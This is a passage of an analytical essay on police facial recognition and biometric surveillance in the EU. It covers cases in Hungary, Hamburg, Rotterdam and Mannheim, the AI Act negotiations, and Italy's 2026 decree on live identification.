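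Dragonfly's technical description does not mention facial recognition. Ragazzi and colleagues were worried because the institutions that store the footage also run the national register of citizens in the same place. IdomSoft, a state-owned company that helps run Dragonfly, also connects the registers of citizens, passports, visas and cars.

Hungary's Facial Image Registry, which holds ordinary document photographs, dates from a 2015 law on border checks and law enforcement. The police, prosecutors, criminal courts, prison service, intelligence agencies, Parliamentary Guard and office of the President of the Republic may use it. A December 2019 law lets police officers photograph anyone not carrying an identity document. An algorithm then returns the five closest matches, and the officer decides who the person is. Ragazzi and colleagues do not consider this mass surveillance, but they note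 that it works only because the state has centralised its databases.

The Hungarian data protection authority found that the Special Service for National Security had used facial recognition to look for missing or wanted people in particular places. In 2019 the system produced 6,000 matches, which led to about 250 stops and four arrests. The figures for 2020 are three matches and 28 stops, which makes no sense if every stop followed a match. Ragazzi and colleagues suspect that the numbers changed because the police had taken over most of the system. It is hard to judge the system's accuracy from these figures.

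Attila Péterfalvi, the head of the authority, objected to Dragonfly in October 2018 because nobody would be responsible for the data. The bodies that uploaded footage would lose control of it and not know who was using it or why, while the data centre would only process it on behalf of others. The government accepted some of his suggestions. The uploading bodies still own their footage, and authorities that want it have to ask them.

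That settled who owned the footage but did little about oversight of the secret services. Ádám Remport, a legal expert interviewed for the study, thought the written rules for them were mostly satisfactory but hard to enforce. Parliament's national security committee needed a majority of its members present, so the governing parties could stop an inquiry by staying away, and had done so several times. Remport stressed that he had no direct evidence of abuse.

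### Facial recognition at banned assemblies

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament passed a law against Pride events, one day after members of the governing majority introduced it. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025) traces the law to a statement by the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, in February 2025. The law required police to ban any assembly that violated Hungary's 2021 "propaganda" law, under which authorities treat Pride events as promoting homosexuality or gender variance. The government justified the change as child protection, according to CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*.

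From 15 April, the law also let the police use facial recognition for every infraction, including jaywalking and attending a banned march, rather than only for those punishable by custody, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. Participants in a banned march face fines of up to €500, about 40% of the median salary, and organisers face up to a year in prison, according to Reclaim's *Hungary's Pride Ban*. The authorities can collect the fines like taxes, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) argues that people have no effective way to challenge them.

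The police usually send images from a case to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, which compares them with the registry. This looks more like after-the-fact identification than live recognition, which is what Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* calls it.

Liberties and three other civil rights groups argued that Hungary's rules violated the AI Act. According to heise online's *Pride parades*, a European Commission spokesperson said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported that seventeen other member states backed a critical statement, and that Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, replied that there was no Pride ban.

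The authorities banned Budapest Pride, but the march became the country's largest anti-government demonstration in years. That autumn the government threatened to prosecute anyone who joined a similar event in Pécs. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hungary 2025* describes the law as allowing blanket use of facial recognition for the pettiest offences. These accounts cover 2025, so they don't show whether the rules still apply in late 2026.

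### Whether searching recordings is worse than live use

The study's second argument for a ban concerns recordings. Ragazzi and colleagues, like the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argue that the difference between live and after-the-fact identification does not matter for fundamental rights. After-the-fact identification may even do more harm, because investigators can pool data from more sources. Ragazzi and colleagues also warn of function creep, in particular that a government could connect searchable databases to live cameras.

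The Hamburg case supports the point about pooling, because the police combined footage from station cameras, television and members of the public. They could then search several days of footage for someone who had not interested them at the time. A person may be able to avoid a square with live facial recognition but can hardly avoid every phone at a demonstration.

The difference in timing still matters. A live alert may send an officer to stop someone within minutes, while the Hamburg investigators had time to ask a prosecutor and check the matches. But a live system can immediately delete the faces of people the police are not looking for, whereas the Hamburg police stored them for about two years. Either method can be the more intrusive, depending on how the police use it.

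The proposed ban also conflicts with the authors' view that the rules of judicial investigation should in principle keep forensic searches from becoming mass surveillance. They write in their recommendations that the forensic use of facial recognition is not RBI "per se", but their first recommendation is to ban "forensic RBI". In their third, they call for supervision or authorisation of after-the-fact systems, which would be unnecessary if the EU had banned them.

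The contradiction largely disappears if we consider whose faces the police process before they suspect anyone. A detective who compares one picture with a collection of mugshots processes the faces of a suspect and of people already on file. In Hamburg the police also needed a suspicion for each search, but by then the software had measured every face it could find in the footage, so the legal safeguards the study relies on came too late to protect those people. The study therefore makes a stronger case against turning bulk footage into a face database than against all after-the-fact searches.

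The evidence on function creep is mixed. The Hamburg government planned to keep the system for future major events, but the police deleted the G20 database and, according to the court, had never linked it to others. German police have sent more facial recognition requests to the INPOL database every year even though crime has fallen, but these requests do not necessarily serve a new purpose. The Hamburg court also held that a data protection authority cannot order a database deleted because of possible future uses unless it shows that those uses are likely. Function creep is therefore easier to use as an argument for new legislation than as one against an existing database.

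Hungary best supports the study's argument. Parliament extended facial recognition from border checks and law enforcement to identity checks in the street, and then to jaywalkers and people who attend a banned march. Ragazzi and colleagues had feared that the registry would be connected to live cameras, but this wasn't necessary because the police can use recorded images. An EU ban on after-the-fact identification would have prohibited this use, but so would a rule limiting such identification to serious crimes. The Hungarian case therefore shows that a firm limit is needed, but not that it has to be a complete ban.

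### Streetlamps in Rotterdam and cameras in Mannheim

In October 2019, a courtyard in the Rotterdam neighbourhood of Lombardijen got twelve new streetlamps fitted with cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and computers. They were part of the Burglary Free Neighbourhood, an experiment funded by the Dutch justice ministry and led by DITSS, a non-profit security institute. The computer in each lamp worked out where people were and which way they were facing. It sent only these values to a data centre, without pictures or any description of the person. The microphones recorded two sound frequencies, enough to tell breaking glass from a barking dog but not to make out words.

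The project planned to detect burglars in two stages. First, an algorithm would learn the usual paths through the courtyard and flag statistically unusual ones. Because children at play also move in unusual ways, a second model, trained with human supervision, would then classify which of the unusual paths were suspicious. In response, the lamps might change colour, play a warning or alert the neighbours. The aim was to deter burglars before they committed a crime, preferably without involving the police.

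The project never got that far. Its first experiment collected 100,000 paths with 20 million data points. The project manager, Guido Delver, told Ragazzi and colleagues that this was too little data to judge whether the method worked. The main difficulty is probably that burglars are rare. If one path in 20,000 belonged to a burglar, the collection would contain five examples, and somebody would have to identify them before the second model could learn from them. The trial ended in March 2021. When the study came out that October, the cameras and microphones were off but still in place.

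Data protection law applies only to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Information can relate to people through its content, its purpose or its effect on them. Data meant to influence someone's behaviour could therefore relate to that person, but a set of positions may not be enough to identify anyone. Ragazzi and colleagues conclude that the project might fall outside data protection law altogether. That seems doubtful for the first step, because the computer in the lamp must analyse video of people to produce the coordinates. The argument is stronger for the stored paths, although a path that regularly ends at the same front door may well point to a resident.

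Function creep was a risk in Rotterdam too. The police wanted access to the cameras when the system detected suspicious behaviour, but the project had deliberately ruled that out. Some residents suggested using the lamps against litter and speeding. The project also considered recording people's build or the colour of their clothes, because the cameras did not cover the whole courtyard and the software lost track of people in the gaps. Ragazzi and colleagues note that privacy seemed to depend on Delver, and rightly ask for legal safeguards.

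The Mannheim police went further in practice. From 2018 they installed 68 cameras in places with more crime and used 20 of them to test software that looks for conspicuous movements. When the software raises an alert, an officer checks the picture, and the police arrive about two minutes later on average. The software sometimes mistook a hug for a threat. Such a mistake could bring a patrol, whereas a false alarm in Rotterdam might have changed the lighting.

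A ban on live or retrospective identification would probably not cover the Rotterdam lamps or the Mannheim software. The ban Ragazzi and colleagues propose includes gait, voice and other behavioural signals, but only where a system uses them to identify people. The lamps were designed not to identify anyone, and the software detects types of movement. Even recording the colour of someone's coat to follow them from one lamp to the next would not necessarily reveal who they were. To stop such projects, the EU would need a rule against automatically judging or steering people's behaviour in public, whether or not the system identifies them. The study also recommends more transparency, independent oversight, systems designed to collect less data and better enforcement of the GDPR's limits on reusing data for new purposes. Those limits would not apply in Rotterdam if the stored paths fall outside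 data protection law.

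## The study in the campaign over the AI Act

### The Commission's draft and the four positions

The draft AI Act that the European Commission published in April 2021 banned police from using live identification in public spaces, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for specific victims of crime and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in crimes on the European Arrest Warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority had to approve the use beforehand, except in emergencies, and each member state could decide whether to allow these uses at all. Police could also identify people after the fact, but the draft classed this as high-risk, so the developer first had to get the system certified by an outside body.

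Ragazzi and colleagues thought the ban read like "a heavy regulation rather than a prohibition". In June 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, went further and wrote that the exceptions were broad enough to make the ban meaningless. They also considered after-the-fact identification just as intrusive as live identification, because it can discourage people from speaking or assembling freely. The campaign network EDRi added that the high-risk rules applied mainly to developers and hardly at all to the authorities that would use the systems.

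Ragazzi and colleagues sort the political actors into four camps. The active promoters were mostly police forces, vendors and mayors such as Christian Estrosi in Nice. Pieter De Crem, a former Belgian interior minister, wanted live recognition used to intercept dangerous people in enclosed places open to the public, and recordings searched to check whether a suspect had been at a crime scene. Ragazzi and colleagues found little support for such views in mainstream EU debate.

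The second camp, which supported the technology with safeguards, was the most powerful. It included the Commission, the member states' governments in the Council, the French data protection authority CNIL and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which argued in 2019 that the effect on rights depends heavily on purpose and context. The camp's main representative in Parliament was the European People's Party (EPP), the large centre-right group. EPP member Emil Radev wanted to prevent mass surveillance but pointed to harmless uses that make people safer, and said, "We want to regulate facial recognition technologies, not ban them." That is a good objection to banning all facial recognition, but the Greens' campaign was about public spaces, where a ban would not affect somebody unlocking a phone. The search for a kidnapped child is a much harder case for supporters of a ban.

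A third camp wanted a moratorium. In January 2021 Parliament asked the Commission to assess the consequences of a moratorium (the study's summary misdates this to 2020). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, called for a moratorium on live recognition and set conditions for other police uses, so the study lists it in two camps. The EDPS went from supporting a moratorium in 2020 to supporting a ban in 2021.

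The fourth camp, which wanted an outright ban, included EDRi, La Quadrature du Net, AlgorithmWatch and the French civil rights ombudsman. According to Ragazzi and colleagues, the Greens were its most vocal supporters in Parliament. On 15 April 2021, after the draft had leaked, Patrick Breyer and 39 other MEPs asked the Commission for a clear ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. The signatories came from the Greens, the Left, the Socialists and the liberal Renew group, along with a few unattached members and one from the far right. They wrote that most citizens wanted such a ban. The French survey in which most respondents accepted facial recognition for security suggests that this was not true, at least in France.

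On 6 October 2021 Parliament voted 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, to adopt a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal justice that called for a ban. Biometric Update reported that members rejected an attempt to remove that call. The study came out nineteen days later, so it can't have persuaded Parliament to take this position.

### The launch and the follow-up study

The group presented the study on 25 October with the interactive map and an hour-long webinar. Breyer and Saskia Bricmont, the Belgian Green MEP who had commissioned the work, hosted the webinar. Greens/EFA's *Current practices of biometric mass surveillance in the EU* (2021) lists the other speakers as Ragazzi, the technology ethicist Jérémy Grosman of the University of Namur, and a representative of Digitale Freiheit, a German initiative that had organised protests against the Südkreuz test. The list includes nobody from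 a police force or a vendor. The programme included two case studies, Brussels Airport and Südkreuz.

According to Biometric Update, Grosman argued that citizens need protection from public institutions as well as from criminals, and that institutions are less stable than the technical systems they install. Someone may trust today's government with a camera network but have no reason to trust the next one. The speakers also said there was little evidence that cameras prevent crime, with or without facial recognition. Breyer criticised the EU for funding surveillance research without controlling where the results were later used and sold.

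The press release was worded less carefully than the study. It referred to an "alarming expansion", and Breyer said in his statement, reprinted by Statewatch (2021), that the study showed "the inefficacy of many of these technologies in fighting crime". Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, quoted him on their "ineffectiveness".

Some of this is accurate, since the Brussels and Rotterdam projects fell short of their goals and the Mannheim software mistook hugs for threats. But Rotterdam and Mannheim tested behaviour detection, so their failures are weak evidence about facial recognition. The Südkreuz police judged two of the three products fit for use, and a test with volunteers could not show whether the cameras reduced crime. Breyer also said that projects had wrongly incriminated citizens, but this claim is hard to connect to any of the main cases. The evidence supports the more modest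 claim that authorities had rarely demonstrated a benefit.

The press release also said that government agencies had "ignored or fought" the warnings of data protection authorities. The Hamburg police did fight the commissioner's order, but the press release left out that they had won in court.

The group also defined biometric mass surveillance more broadly. For Ragazzi and colleagues, the monitoring has to be indiscriminate. Greens/EFA's webinar page added "arbitrarily targeted" monitoring, which could include the police repeatedly checking a single activist. The wider definition made it easier to demand a ban on targeted use, because campaigners no longer had to show that a search for one person affects everybody in the crowd.

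A second study commissioned by Greens/EFA, *Impacts of the use of biometric and behavioural mass surveillance technologies*, followed in February 2022. The French MEP Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield was responsible for it. The study deals with human rights and the rule of law, and argues that authorities had not shown the technology to be effective or even allowed a serious debate about prohibiting it. It also argues that people could suffer very serious consequences if their biometric identifiers were stolen or used for a new purpose, and that processing such intimate data without consent offends their dignity. The study proposes a ban on biometric recognition "at the very least in publicly accessible places". The group's summary called the alternative "the road to totalitarianism". Presenting only these two options leaves out regulated use, which the Commission, the CNIL and the EPP proposed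 and which eventually became law.

The first study supplied the campaign with places, vendors and numbers, and the second with reasons why the practice was wrong in principle. Yet the group hardly connected the two in public. Patrick Breyer promoted the second study in his statement about the Paris Olympics, with cases from France, Britain and Romania. He referred readers to Parliament's vote and to Reclaim Your Face, a petition by civil society groups for a ban, but not to the first study, which his group had published a little over three months earlier.

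### From Parliament's ban to the final Act

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position would have banned live identification in publicly accessible spaces without exception, for companies as well as the police. It would also have banned after-the-fact identification, except where the police needed it to prosecute a serious crime and a judge had approved. The EPP tried and failed to restore exceptions for live use.

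This was close to what Ragazzi and colleagues had recommended, but the documented influence runs from the campaign to the study. They presented their main recommendation as being in line with the EDPB and EDPS on public spaces, and with EDRi on treating live and after-the-fact identification alike. Parliament had also endorsed a ban before the study appeared. The study may have given MEPs useful examples during the negotiations, and the press coverage shows that it reached a Brussels audience. Showing that it changed the law would require evidence such as an amendment that relied on it or a negotiator who credited it, and the launch material and press reports contain none.

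Several governments wanted fewer limits on police use of facial recognition. In the deal of December 2023, Parliament's negotiators gave up their demand for a complete ban on live use and obtained stricter conditions for the exceptions. Breyer attacked the deal, saying it opened the way to biometric mass surveillance. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Most of the Greens/EFA group voted for it because the Act regulated far more than facial recognition and still restricted live use more tightly than the Commission's draft.

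| Recommendation of the study | Final AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Ban live and after-the-fact identification in public spaces, including "targeted" use | Bans live police use with three exceptions; allows after-the-fact use as high-risk |
| 2. Publish the key features of each system, even for police use, and add independent oversight | Requires registration, but police entries are in a non-public part of the database |
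| 3. Create a centralised authorisation process in which every relevant authority has a veto | Leaves authorisation to national courts or authorities |
| 4. Promote designs that protect rights and collect less data; assess effects on rights | Requires public bodies to assess effects on rights, but not to choose non-biometric methods |
| 5. Enforce limits on reusing data for new purposes | Leaves this mainly to data protection law; bans building face databases by untargeted scraping |
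| 6. Support civil society and digital rights litigation | Lets people complain to a supervisory authority; provides no litigation fund |
| 7. Consider the global industry, including exports | Covers foreign vendors selling in the EU; does not control exports |

The first recommendation is the easiest to check against the Act, which mostly did not adopt it. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) lists the three exceptions for live use: searches for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, prevention of an imminent terrorist threat, and identification of suspects in a limited list of serious crimes. The Act itself also covers victims of sexual exploitation and imminent threats to life. For suspects, the listed crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, one year more than in the draft. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of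 a specific person they are looking for. They need prior approval from a judicial or independent administrative authority, except in an emergency, when they must request it within 24 hours. A member state that wants to use any exception must first pass a national law.

The Act goes beyond the Commission's draft on after-the-fact identification by putting duties on the police as well as on developers. An officer who searches recordings for a suspect or a convicted person must get approval from a judicial or administrative authority beforehand or request it within 48 hours. Police do not need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the crime. Each search must be necessary to investigate a specific crime. The Act also forbids the police to use such systems in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing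 person, or to make decisions that harm somebody on the basis of a match alone.

These rules partly meet Ragazzi and colleagues' third recommendation, which called for supervision or authorisation of after-the-fact systems. The rules would probably have allowed the Hamburg G20 searches, since a prosecutor had ordered each one against a specific suspect. The Hamburg commissioner objected to the measuring of every face in the footage before those searches, a step the Act regulates much less closely.

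The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. In January, more than 20 civil rights groups had urged the Commission to put human rights first in its guidelines on the Act, according to Biometric Update's *EU ban on high risk AI comes into force*. The Commission published the guidelines on prohibited practices two days after the bans took effect. They are not binding, but they help clarify when live identification becomes after-the-fact identification, which the Act leaves open. The Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Police therefore can't avoid the stricter rules for live identification by waiting a few minutes while a demonstration is still going on.

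The high-risk rules, including those on searches of recordings, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, to give companies time to prepare. The proposal did not change the ban on live identification. It would delay the rules on the more common practice, since eleven states were already searching police databases by face in 2021.

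### Italy's live facial recognition

Italy became the main test of the exceptions. Its data protection authority, the Garante, had declared the police's SARI Real Time system unlawful in 2021. Biometric Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority* reports that the system would have compared passers-by with a database of up to 10,000 faces, and that the Garante considered this indiscriminate mass surveillance. In March 2026, the police could still lawfully use only after-the-fact identification, according to Hermes Center (2026), a digital rights group that campaigned with Amnesty International Italy and four other organisations.

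Rome's Olimpico stadium had a system that could compare a wanted person's face with those of all the spectators after a crime. Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told the Senate in March 2025 that it complied with privacy rules. IrpiMedia reported that about two months later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, challenged the system and the ministry suspended it.

The government sent parliament a draft decree on police use of AI on 24 June 2026, according to Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). Piantedosi said there was "no generalised Big Brother", Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Opponents did not believe him, mainly because Article 10 would have let the police collect the biometric data of people passing through squares, stadiums or public events and keep it for seven days in case somebody committed a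 crime. The government replied that collection and recognition were separate stages, and that biometric processing would start only after an offence. The Garante wanted this written explicitly into the text and thought the places were defined too broadly.

On 30 July the Chamber of Deputies halted its vote after criticism from the opposition, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). A Commission spokesperson warned that the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements in public. Brando Benifei, the Italian Social Democrat who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, told Magenta's outlet that the decree could allow mass collection of biometric data, and announced an urgent question to the Commission.

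The government approved an amended decree on 4 August. Police may keep images from sensitive places for seven days but may not process them biometrically in advance, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026). After a crime, they may use the software only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. The ban on advance processing is a real improvement, because nobody measures the faces in a crowd when no crime has happened. The same distinction between footage and face templates mattered in Hamburg. After a crime, however, the software must still analyse other spectators' faces to find the suspect in a stadium's recordings.

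Article 8 allows live identification to prevent specific serious threats and to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Police must build a separate database for each purpose and delete it when the authorisation expires. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, an authorisation lasts up to fifteen days, can be extended for another fifteen, and must specify the area and the people sought. In urgent cases, police can start after telling the prosecutor orally. They then have 24 hours to request authorisation, and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide.

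Critics objected that a prosecutor, who represents one side in a criminal case, would give the authorisation instead of a judge. According to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), deputy justice minister Francesco Paolo Sisto said prosecutors and judges would share the task but did not specify how. Il Giornale called this a double check. In Il Sole 24 Ore's later account of Article 8, however, the prosecutor alone decides on live use.

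The critics have some support in EU case law. In the Estonian case *Prokuratuur* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and may later bring the charges is not independent enough to authorise police access to phone data. The judgment does not decide the matter, because Italian prosecutors are members of the judiciary and independent of the government, and Article 8 concerns prevention rather than an ongoing prosecution. But it is hard to see why scanning the faces in a public square should need a less independent check than obtaining one person's phone records.

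A second dispute concerns what happens if the police never receive the authorisation. They must then stop, delete the data and not use the results, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The Garante had approved the draft on 14 July on condition that the law define this exception. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the government referred only to the general decree on police data, so officers might be able to keep some of what they collected without permission. The newspaper gave this as one reason the decree had still not been published in the Official Gazette, which was required for it to take effect.

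On 1 October 2026, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy had begun to deploy the technology and that the Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance across Europe.
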